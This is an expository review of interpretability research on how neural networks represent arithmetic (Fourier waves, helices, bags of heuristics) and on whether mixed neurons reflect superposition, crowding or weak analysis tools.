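Training on modular addition does not always produce single-frequency neurons. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with one ReLU neuron can fail to settle on a single frequency, and that this failure persists under several natural training procedures. The counterexample does not rule out waves, only the claim that training on this task is enough to give each neuron a single frequency.

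### An unusually favourable task

The symmetry of modular addition largely determines the features. Adding 1 to a has the same effect as adding 1 to b, and either change moves the answer one step around the circle. Waves suit this symmetry because shifting a wave changes only its phase. Researchers therefore knew to look for waves. For P = 113 there are only 56 possible frequencies, and a Fourier transform shows which ones a network uses.

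*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) makes a similar argument about embeddings. If a network represents the numbers along a continuous closed curve and satisfies the rules a + b = b + a and (a + b) + c = a + (b + c), the curve must wind around a torus. Circles at several frequencies together produce such a curve. Morwani and colleagues extended their theorem to some other symmetric tasks, such as combining rearrangements of five objects, where the features come from matrices that represent the rearrangements.

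Gromov's derivation also covers rules such as a² + b², where the network can transform each number separately before adding. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports periodic weights like the derived ones in networks that add four numbers with P = 11. But the method does not extend to every short formula. Gromov's network never exceeded 1% test accuracy on a³ + ab² + b, even after training on 90% of the table.

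The task is also easier than the toy models of superposition in one respect, because it has no shortage of neurons. The transformer studied by Nanda and colleagues had 512 neurons for ten important directions. Its features are not sparse either, since every number has a position on every circle and a typical neuron is active on about half of the inputs. The unwanted signals cancel because many neurons have the same frequency and different phases, whereas a layer with more features than neurons relies on features rarely being active together.

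## Addition in large language models

Several studies found that language models place numbers on circles, like the networks trained only on modular addition. There is no obvious reason for them to do so, since they learn ordinary addition, where answers keep growing instead of wrapping around, and sums are a small part of their training text. The studies disagree about whether the circles amount to an algorithm.

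### Waves with periods 2, 5 and 10

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model. They trained it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.7% of new questions correctly. They then converted each layer's output into scores for the possible answers and split the scores into waves along the number line. Slow waves favoured a broad range around the correct answer. Among the fast waves, those with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. A wave with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and one with period 10 peaks at every number with the right last digit.

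To find out whether the model needs these waves, the researchers removed the slow or the fast ones from the layers' outputs and measured accuracy again:

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast (periods of about 10 or less) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The MLP layers therefore mainly supply the rough size of the answer, while attention supplies most of the information about its last digit. Consistent with this, removing slow waves from the MLP layers led to errors such as 10, 50 or 100, while removing fast waves from attention led to errors of less than 6. But removing the MLP layers' fast waves does much more harm when attention's fast waves are missing too, which shows that the MLP layers also provide some of the fast waves.

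The model learned the waves from ordinary text rather than from the addition questions. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on the questions alone, starting from random weights, it reached 94.4% accuracy, developed no fast waves and was often off by one. A smaller model, GPT-2-small, reached only 54% from random weights, but 100% in all five runs when given fixed number embeddings from a pretrained model. In modular addition, networks learned the waves from the task itself.

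Zhou and colleagues also found the waves in GPT-J and Phi-2, which they prompted with four examples instead of fine-tuning. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they could examine only the answers, and every error was a multiple of 10. This is weak evidence for waves, since a missed carry in column addition also gives an error of 10.

A periodic pattern in the embeddings also doesn't guarantee that a linear readout can recover a number's last digit. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found the same periods in simple counts of how often each number occurs in text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM (an older kind of language model) on the same text. The LSTM's embeddings had the stronger period-10 wave, but a linear readout recovered the last digit from them no better than chance. The transformer scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. In the LSTM, numbers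 that shared a last digit differed so much in other ways that the groups for different digits overlapped.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested how three models use such waves. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a number a by nine values:

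a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A linear map turns these values into a vector in the residual stream. The sines and cosines place the number on four circles, and the first value stretches the circles into a helix. This first value is the linear part and represents the number's overall size, which modular addition does not need.

To test the description, they used patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activations at that number with the helix for the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. At the most effective layer, the helix raised the score by 7.21, about 86% of the 8.34 rise from the complete original activations. A standard nine-dimensional summary of the activations raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random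 order had no such effect.

The helix was less complete for some other tasks. When GPT-J had to multiply a number by 1.5, the helix recovered 5.16 out of 7.86, and the standard summary did better.

In GPT-J, attention copies the helices of both numbers, a and b, to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build most of the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. When Kantamneni and Tegmark kept only the 1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect (4,587 neurons) and set the rest to their average activations, the model still completed 80% of the prompts. They then fitted the input of each neuron they had kept with a formula made of linear terms and waves in a, b and a + b. Replacing the real inputs with these fits preserved about 75% of the performance. Each formula has 27 adjustable numbers, whereas a short formula at a single frequency described most neurons in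 the modular-addition transformer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm, which adds angles, but they could not isolate the step that combines two helices into a third. Research on modular addition found more than one way to perform that step, so finding helices before and after it does not show which algorithm the models use. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. The researchers suspect this is because Llama uses SwiGLU neurons.

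### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached the opposite conclusion from a partly overlapping set of models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3. Their prompts were bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300 and all four basic operations. They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. To rank neurons, they replaced one activation at a time with its value from another problem and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of 16 middle and late layers were enough to preserve most of the model's performance on an operation.

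Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One in layer 24 is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of those answers. Other neurons respond to numbers with a certain remainder or digit pattern, or to two equal numbers. Each neuron slightly raises the score of the correct answer, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

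To classify a neuron, the researchers compared the problems a rule covers with an equal number of problems that activate the neuron most strongly. If more than 60% matched, the neuron counted as following the rule. 91% of the selected neurons followed at least one rule. This does not mean that the rules describe these neurons completely, because a neuron could count as following a rule even if nearly 40% of the problems did not match, and the researchers wrote the list of rules after looking at the neurons.

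Ablations gave stronger evidence. Accuracy was 95% before any neurons were switched off. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that the rule covers, and by less on other problems. The researchers could also predict which neurons mattered for a particular problem. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules matched the problem reduced accuracy almost to zero.

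The rules also help to explain errors, though only slightly. When Llama answered a problem incorrectly, the matching neurons gave the correct answer a little less support in total than when it answered correctly. Missing rules were not the cause, because the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average.

Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia every 10,000 training steps, starting with the version at step 23,000, the earliest they found to be good at arithmetic. Rules already explained most of the model's arithmetic by then, and the final rules developed gradually. The researchers saw no switch from memorisation to a general algorithm like the one in modular addition, although one could have happened before step 23,000.

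### Two paths to 95

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and showed how approximate and exact rules can work together. They replaced the model's MLP layers with a second network whose features are sparse and easier to interpret, then followed the connections between those features.

When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the answer. In this path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. A parallel path computes the last digit. In that path, a feature for one number ending in 6 and the other in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95.

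To test this, the researchers reversed the sign of individual features' activations. Reversing the feature for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, which has the original tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the feature for "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the two paths do not explain everything. When Claude explained its answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the 1.

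The last-digit path needs its middle step because a neuron that simply adds a contribution from each number cannot pick out sums that end in 5. If it fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Pythia may need to scramble athletes' names for the same reason.

Features of a replacement network might not correspond to anything in the original model. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found the same kinds of features in single MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In layer 21, one neuron tracks the last digit of the sum and another tracks whether the sum is odd or even. A neuron in layer 28 tracks the tens digit.

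### The same sum as rules and as waves

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research into two camps, one that found algorithms and one that found heuristics. Writing out 36 + 59 both ways shows how much the two descriptions overlap:

| Rule for the sum | Period | Angle of 36 + angle of 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Odd | 2 | 0° + 180° = 180° |
| Multiple of 5 | 5 | 72° + 288° = 360°, the same as 0° |
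| Ends in 5 | 10 | 216° + 324° = 540°, the same as 180° |
| Near 95 | 100 | 129.6° + 212.4° = 342° |

A single neuron can fit both descriptions. Suppose that the residual stream already contains the helix for a sum s, and that a ReLU neuron's input is

cos(36° × (s − 5)) − 0.9

The cosine is 1 if s ends in 5 and at most 0.81 otherwise, so the neuron fires only for sums ending in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would say it follows a digit rule, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would fit its input with a wave of period 10. A second neuron, with input cos(3.6° × (s − 95)) − 0.95, uses a wave of period 100. It follows a range rule, firing for sums from 90 to 100, though it also fires for sums from 190 up. Of the sums from 0 to 100, only 95 activates both neurons.

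We can also score each possible answer by adding the four waves with equal weight. The correct answer, 95, scores 4. The neighbouring answers 94 and 96 score only 1.12, but 85 and 105 score 3.81 because only the slowest wave distinguishes them from 95. A model that relied on this code would tend to make errors of 10. It would also confuse 95 with 195, since all four periods divide 100, unless it used the linear part of the helix or a slower wave.

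The two accounts partly disagree. In its tracing, Anthropic found features for numbers with particular leading digits, which the helix's few waves do not describe. A model could also have rules that use periodic features without having a method that works for every sum. The clock algorithm applies one formula to all inputs, whereas a bag of rules can have gaps and inconsistencies that depend on which sums occurred in training.

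### Neurons grouped by period

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that fit both accounts. They studied sums of numbers from 1 to 100, as well as questions about months, weekdays and hours. They identified the residual stream directions that carry the answer by finding ones that changed the model's output as predicted when swapped between prompts. In all the tasks, the model combined the two inputs mainly in the layer 18 MLP. They then selected the 28 neurons in that MLP whose output weights pointed most strongly along the answer directions for sums.

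These 28 neurons make up about 0.2% of the layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in the layer instead left accuracy at 86%, with most of the new errors on sums of two large numbers. The selection had probably missed some neurons with long periods.

The neurons form groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group responds at its own period and writes to the circle with that period. On each circle, the neurons' outputs add up to an arrow that points to the angle of the answer. Networks trained on modular addition also combine neurons that share a frequency, so this part of their mechanism seems to carry over to large language models.

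The neurons also look like rules. One period-5 neuron multiplies two values. When the question is about hours, one value responds to starting times that are multiples of 5, and the other responds to offsets that leave remainder 1 when divided by 5. The neuron covers one entry in an addition table modulo 5, and its output is also one of the arrows on the period-5 circle. Two other neurons help to distinguish odd from even sums. With both switched off, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

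This is the most direct evidence that the two accounts can describe the same neurons, but it covers only 28 neurons in one layer of one model, whereas Nikankin and colleagues studied 3,200 neurons for each operation. Feucht and colleagues chose neurons that write to the directions carrying the answer, so they could have missed rules that work in other ways.

### Months without modulo 12

"What month is six months after August?" is a modular-addition problem with P = 12. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama first computes 8 + 6 = 14, with the same neurons it uses for ordinary sums, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It does this instead of adding angles, even though it represents months on a circle.

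They showed this by patching between the two kinds of problem. When they copied the answer directions from 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied them from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model output the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. For August plus six months, this means 14 or 114. This confusion is expected, because features with periods that divide 100 take the same values at both numbers. The researchers suggest that questions about months don't require the model to represent hundreds.

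This test recovered the correct sum even for 63% of the questions about months that the model answered incorrectly. The model had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. The periodic features therefore carried over from the toy model, but their periods suit decimal notation rather than the task.

### No single algorithm for every sum

A single clean algorithm that covers all inputs has not carried over to large language models. But these models reuse many of the same neurons across formats, which is one reason to keep looking for a more unified account. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared plain sums, word problems and Python code in three Llama 3 models. They ranked neurons separately for each format and kept those that ranked highly in all three. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another,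 they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures for addition and subtraction. However, the neurons are in the second half of the model, where a linear readout can already recover the answer, so the copied activations may have supplied the answer instead of restarting the calculation.

Adding longer numbers requires carrying from one group of digits to the next, which studies of short sums mostly leave out. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work by Baeumel and colleagues that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as one token. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) uses errors to infer what happened to the carry. A digit that is one too low suggests a missed carry, and a digit that is one too high suggests an unneeded carry.

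*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained a small transformer to multiply four-digit numbers, with a space before each digit of the answer, and found that it represented the carry explicitly at the space. The paper argues that this result is compatible with the heuristics found in large pretrained models, because their training data never required them to learn a systematic carry.

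## Is crowding the reason neurons look mixed in trained networks?

Arithmetic neurons are easier to explain than most because researchers know what an addition problem contains and can check a neuron's responses against it. They can't do this for most neurons in a trained network, many of which respond to things that seem unrelated. The toy models explain this as crowding, in which a network with more features than neurons puts several rare features on each neuron. But features can also share a neuron by chance, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and a poor analysis tool can make a neuron that responds to one feature look as if it responds to several. Researchers have to distinguish these causes without a list of the network's features.

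### The car circuit

In 2020, *Zoom In* introduced superposition with a circuit from the image classifier InceptionV1 that includes a neuron that detects cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues expected another car neuron in the next layer, but found the car signal spread over several neurons that seemed to detect mainly dogs. They concluded that spreading the signal saves neurons. If cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer could recognise cars from the unusual combination of "dog" neurons that cars activate.

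This explanation requires a later layer to read the combination. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah in 2019, reported in October 2026 that nothing reads it. The journalist 高 (2026) describes in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* how Cammarata's team used AI agents to trace the signal and ablate parts of the circuit. The team found that the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and have two matching sides, such as a dog's face or the front of a car. The car signal passes through these neurons on its way to the circuits that classify cars. On this account, the network is combining "car" with "facing forward", which is an ordinary step in recognising an object.

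The neurons looked like dog detectors partly because researchers judged them using images adjusted to activate them as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training data contain far more dogs than cars, and many of its neurons respond to dogs, so the adjustments tend to drift towards dog images and stay there.

Cammarata gives a similar explanation for 4e:55, the neuron that appeared to respond to both cats and cars. The newer method keeps the adjusted image's activations close to those that real images produce, and also looks for images that inhibit the neuron. According to Cammarata, the neuron detects V shapes. Foxes' pointed faces, flames and the jets from a fireboat excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels inhibit it. The flames and water jets support this explanation because a neuron that merely stored "cat" and "car" would not be expected to respond to them.

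Cammarata knows of no second published circuit like the one in *Zoom In*, so the re-examination removes the main example of superposition in this network. It does not rule out other features spread over several neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers and found curve detectors that filled gaps in the set known from single neurons. The autoencoders also split some mixed neurons into purer features. Cammarata's team, however, found that sparse autoencoder features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. An autoencoder can find a direction that the network never uses, so the missing curve detectors need the same test as the car circuit, which is whether a later layer uses them.

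### Clearer neurons without a larger network

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with architectural changes that other researchers later introduced to help deep layers learn. With the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. If the original neurons had been hard to interpret simply because there were too many features for the number of neurons, the retrained ones should have been hard to interpret too.

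However, how much room a network has depends on its architecture as well as its number of neurons. InceptionV1 has no residual connections, so each layer's neurons must carry everything that later steps need. Residual connections let information bypass a layer, which leaves its neurons freer to compute new things. ConvNeXt, one of the modern architectures that 高 mentions, has these connections. Some architectural changes might therefore relieve crowding without adding neurons. Cammarata does describe InceptionV1's later layers as overflowing, but attributes this to a failure of learning that the changes fixed.

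Varying the size of the network is a more direct test. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly interpretable. The larger networks had separate neurons for specific kinds of car, while a single neuron in the smaller ones responded to many kinds. Neurons were coarser in smaller networks, but they did not start to combine unrelated things.

A more extreme experiment, described by 高, reduced one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10, with no path around the layer, and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were still interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two responded to the various kinds of circle.

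These results count against crowding as an explanation of mixed neurons in this family of image networks. They conflict less with the toy models, because most of those use independent features, which have no coarser version. A network without enough room for such features has to drop some or let them overlap. When toy features always occurred together, small networks also merged them. The toy networks let features overlap only when the features were rare, and curves are common in photographs. Squeezing a layer whose features are rare and unrelated would be a harder test of Cammarata's claim.

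### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixing to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron learns during training to detect inputs related to those it already detects, then inputs related to the new ones. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". 高 describes a neuron in an image model that detected rapeseed flowers and came to detect other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli.

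The idea first appeared in *Multimodal Neurons*, a 2021 paper Cammarata worked on before watching neurons develop during training. Cammarata has since retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret. They expanded to neighbouring features rather than acquiring arbitrary new ones.

Under superposition, a network combines features in a neuron only because they rarely occur together, so a researcher who knows one of the features can infer almost nothing about the others. If the neuron instead developed from one feature to the next, the researcher can trace that development and may not need a second network to separate the features.

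People can connect almost any two things if they are allowed enough steps. A path can run from rapeseed flowers to broccoli through yellow things and dogs, but it could just as easily end at tennis balls or tractors. The order in which a neuron's responses appear during training is better evidence than a path invented afterwards, because the order could contradict the explanation. As a control, researchers could also mix the inputs that excite two unrelated neurons and ask the same people or AI agents to find a path through them. If they succeeded as often as they do with real neurons, finding a path would be little evidence that a neuron's responses are related.

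Recursive generalization is also compatible with some crowding. A shortage of neurons might determine how broad a range of inputs each neuron responds to, while similarity determines which inputs those are. That would fit the finding that one broad car neuron splits into several specific ones when the network has more neurons.

### Replies to the essay

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and several researchers were unconvinced. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes three of their responses. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it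 significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata acknowledged that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured something related to that last question. The study covered 23 open language models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each token, it kept the most active neurons, set the rest to zero, and asked how many the model needed for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. That limit came from an experiment on a single model by Tigges and colleagues.

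Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, the neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted the tokens.

These figures show how much work remains after every neuron has been labelled, since 286,000 clear labels don't explain a single prediction. The figures don't show whether the neurons mix features, because a neuron that represents one feature can be among many needed to process a token, and a neuron that mixes features can be active very rarely.

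### Phrases in early layers

The strongest argument for crowding in language models comes from short phrases. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases. Only a small fraction of these are useful to a model, but they could still far outnumber the neurons in a layer.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for such features with sparse probing. A sparse probe predicts whether a feature is present using at most k neurons in a layer, while an ordinary probe can use all of them. If one neuron is enough, the feature may have its own neuron. If the probe needs several neurons that each also respond to other things, the layer may be storing the feature in superposition.

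Researchers have to choose the comparison texts carefully. If they look for a politician feature by comparing politicians' names with random words, the probe may find a neuron for people in general. With only other people's names as the comparison, it may find one for political content.

Gurnee and colleagues tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In middle layers, single neurons seemed to represent broad properties of the text, such as whether it was Python code. In early layers, many neurons responded to large collections of unrelated phrases, and the models represented a phrase such as "social security" with a combination of these neurons.

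For example, suppose three neurons respond to "social security" and each also responds to 50 other phrases. If those other phrases differ from neuron to neuron, all three are strongly active together only for "social security". The combination identifies the phrase, like a codeword in the toy models, so labelling the neurons one at a time would miss the phrase.

Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not use the combination of neurons it found. Limiting the probe to a few neurons makes accidental success less likely, but comparing the result with one from an untrained layer would still be useful.

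Gurnee and colleagues also examined the weights, expecting crowded neurons to have large input weights and negative biases, as in some toy models. They concluded from these statistics that the first quarter of MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest. But the biases are ambiguous evidence, because in the networks of Jermyn and colleagues the neurons for single features were the ones with negative biases, which removed interference from a compressed input. Negative biases in a transformer could therefore be a response to crowding in the residual stream, even if each neuron represents only one feature.

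Linsefors expects features to share dimensions in the residual stream but not to share neurons. The residual stream has to hold far more features than it has dimensions, so it needs compression more. If features shared neurons as well, Linsefors argues, the interference would be too great, and correcting it would probably take more resources than the sharing saved. Linsefors also points out that VPD, a method that splits a model's weights into parts, found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there were neurons. This is close to a direct test of whether neurons are scarce, but it depends on VPD finding all the parts and not merging several into one.

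### An activation function that discourages sharing

Anthropic researchers approached the question differently in 2022 by making it harder for a model to spread a feature over several neurons. They replaced the usual activation function with SoLU, short for softmax linear unit:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax gives each neuron in the layer a share that depends on how its input compares with the others', and the shares add up to 1. If three neurons receive inputs of 6, 0 and 0, the first gets a share close to 1 and outputs 5.97. If each receives 2, each gets a share of one third and outputs 0.67. Spreading a feature over three neurons therefore reduces the total output from about 6 to 2.

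The researchers compared ordinary and SoLU models with between 1 and 64 layers. At each of five sizes, evaluators looked at 60 neurons from each kind of model without knowing which kind they came from. For each neuron, they read about 20 pieces of text that strongly activated it and judged whether they could quickly see what it responded to. They could for 35% of the neurons in ordinary models and 60% in SoLU models.

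At first, SoLU also reduced the models' performance to that of models 30–50% smaller. This would be expected if the models had been benefiting from shared neurons, but it isn't conclusive, because the softmax in SoLU also changes what a layer can compute in other ways.

Adding a normalisation step after SoLU restored the model's performance, but it may also have restored some of the sharing of neurons between features. Normalisation rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. If no neuron is strongly active, this can amplify a faint pattern spread over many neurons enough for later layers to use it. The researchers suspected that part of the recovery came from features hidden in this way. Although more neurons had become readable, some of the remaining features had probably become harder to find. The result is moderate evidence for crowding, and a reason not to judge a model only by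 its most readable neurons.

### Scaling laws

Superposition may also help explain why larger language models have lower loss. In a 2025 study cited by Shi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues predict that the part of the loss caused by interference falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the width of the representation.

The reason is geometric. The squared overlaps between n unit-length directions add up to at least n(n − m)/m, as in the pentagon example, so their average over the n(n − 1) ordered pairs is at least

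(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

which is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. Random directions have nearly the same average. If every feature has a direction and the loss grows with the squared overlaps, doubling the width should halve this part of the loss.

Liu and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for language models, which is close to the predicted value of 1, though the stated range excludes it. With the fitted exponent, doubling the width divides this part of the loss by about 1.88 instead of 2.

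The measured overlaps are in the output head, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each token. The smallest GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and only 768 dimensions, so its token directions have to overlap however the model is trained. The output head has no neurons, so the result does not show that MLP neurons are crowded. Wider models also usually have more layers and more neurons, so it is hard to attribute the whole improvement to reduced overlap.

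### How to measure the shares

Nobody has measured how much of the apparent mixing in a trained network comes from each of crowding, chance and weak tools. Estimates of the share of readable neurons run from under 2% in GPT-2, to 35% in Anthropic's ordinary models, to about 90% in Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, but these studies used different models and standards. The choice of tool clearly affects the results. One tool made a neuron that responds to the Titanic appear to have unrelated jobs. The neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next, which the tool missed because it analyzed only the preceding text.

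To separate the causes, researchers could train the same language model with different numbers of MLP neurons while keeping the residual stream, the depth and the data the same. They could then split each apparently mixed neuron into two copies and continue training, as Lecomte and colleagues proposed. Neurons that seem pure would receive the same treatment as a control. The causes predict different results:

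| Cause | With twice as many neurons | After splitting a neuron | With a better tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding | Mixing falls, and disappears once every feature has a neuron | Loss falls more than in the control | Neuron still looks mixed |
| Chance | About half as many mixed neurons, if the toy formula holds | Loss hardly changes | Neuron still looks mixed |
| Weak tools | No particular change | Loss hardly changes | Mixing disappears |

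Splitting cannot show whether neurons are mixed by chance or only look mixed because the tool is weak, so the researchers would also need to measure how often their tool is wrong. They could merge pairs of well-understood neurons and count how many of these artificial mixtures the tool detects, then count how many pure neurons it wrongly classifies as mixed.

Suppose the tool reports 30 of every 100 neurons as mixed, and the check shows that it detects 90% of mixed neurons and wrongly reports 10% of pure ones. Then 25 neurons are really mixed. The tool finds 22.5 of them and wrongly reports 7.5 pure ones. If splitting lowers the loss for 15 of the 30 reported neurons, crowding accounts for half of the apparent mixing, chance for a quarter, and the tool's errors for a quarter. Researchers would still have to check whether the separated features were related, because splitting a broad car neuron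 into two specific ones could also lower the loss.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) developed a complementary measurement for connections. They trained a one-layer transformer, divided it into interpretable parts, and scored each connection between parts by how much it affects the output and whether it helps or harms the model. Some connections are useless or harmful side effects of sending many features through a narrow residual stream. Measuring how the harm changes with the width of the stream would show how much crowding in the stream harms the model, separately from any crowding among the neurons.

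The main difficulty is that a larger model may learn more features, so adding neurons may not reduce crowding. The experiment would therefore work best with generated text in which the researchers know every feature and can keep the features fixed while changing the number of neurons.

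## What individual neurons do in current language models

In 2023, researchers had little success interpreting individual neurons. When Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of their one-layer transformer on a 14-point scale, the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not guess what it represented. OpenAI's automated study of GPT-2 found good explanations for only about 1.7% of neurons. By late 2026, several groups had reported that most neurons in much larger models have a role that people can describe. The models and tools had improved, but researchers were also concentrating on a neuron's strongest activations and its effects, instead of trying to explain everything that makes it fire.

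### Gated neurons and their two signs

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a SwiGLU neuron, the gated kind in Llama and Qwen, by three vectors: a gate vector, a linear input vector and an output vector v. The neuron takes two readings of the residual stream x,

g = w_gate · x and u = w_in · x

and its activation is

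a = Swish(g) × u, where Swish(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

Swish resembles ReLU, except that negative inputs give small negative outputs, never below about −0.28. The neuron then adds a times v to the stream. A large positive g opens the gate, and the sign of u determines whether the neuron adds v or subtracts it:

| Gate reading g | Linear reading u | Activation | Effect on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
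| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | adds 5.7v |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | subtracts 5.7v |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 | subtracts 0.28v |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 | adds 0.28v |

When g is large, Swish(g) is close to g, so the activation is roughly gu, which equals (g + u)²/4 − (g − u)²/4. Inputs along w_gate + w_in therefore produce strong positive activations, and inputs along w_gate − w_in produce strong negative ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) note in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that these two directions are roughly perpendicular. Knowing what causes a neuron's positive activations reveals little about what causes its negative ones, so researchers separately describe the two signs, which Cammarata calls the neuron's poles.

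In many neurons, the gate vector and the linear input vector are nearly perpendicular but seem to represent the same concept. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. It should help in a crowded residual stream, because interference is unlikely to produce a strong false signal along both directions at once. If each reading is a tenth of its full strength, their product is a hundredth of its full strength.

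Gerstner and Schütze also compared the direction each neuron detects with the direction it writes, across 12 models. Some neurons add more of the direction they detect, and others remove it. Neurons that add dominate in the early and middle layers, while later layers tend more towards removal. They suggest that the early neurons build up the representations of concepts that a model needs to recall facts.

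### How few neurons a behavior needs

If neurons are useful units, a small set of them should account for a particular behavior. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model should prefer "like" after "The athlete that the managers" and "likes" after "The athlete that the manager". The researchers measured this preference as the difference between the two verbs' scores.

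To find the responsible neurons, they ran the model on both sentences and multiplied the change in each neuron's activation by a gradient, which estimates how much the gap would change per unit of activation. Gradients can be misleading in a very nonlinear network, so their method, RelP, freezes the nonlinear parts at their values for the given sentence. A gated neuron then becomes the product of its two readings, g and u, and a constant. For example, if the constant is 1, g is 2 and u is 3, the activation is 6. Multiplying each reading by its gradient credits 6 to g and 6 to u. These credits add up to 12, twice the activation, so RelP halves both.

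The researchers kept the highest-scoring neurons and set all the others to their average activations. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb. Keeping about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons preserved almost the whole gap, and removing only those neurons almost eliminated it. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were about the same size.

Earlier comparisons favoured the autoencoders, partly because the comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output instead of its neurons. Those coordinates have no activation function of their own, and circuits made of them were about 100 times larger than circuits made of neurons. This is good evidence that the neuron axes are special in a trained model as well as in theory.

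A small circuit is weaker evidence that each neuron has only one role, because the circuit for every input can be small even if the network shares all its neurons between inputs. In the hand-built network that recognised eight athletes with six neurons, the circuit for Peyton Manning has only three neurons, but each of them is also used for three other athletes.

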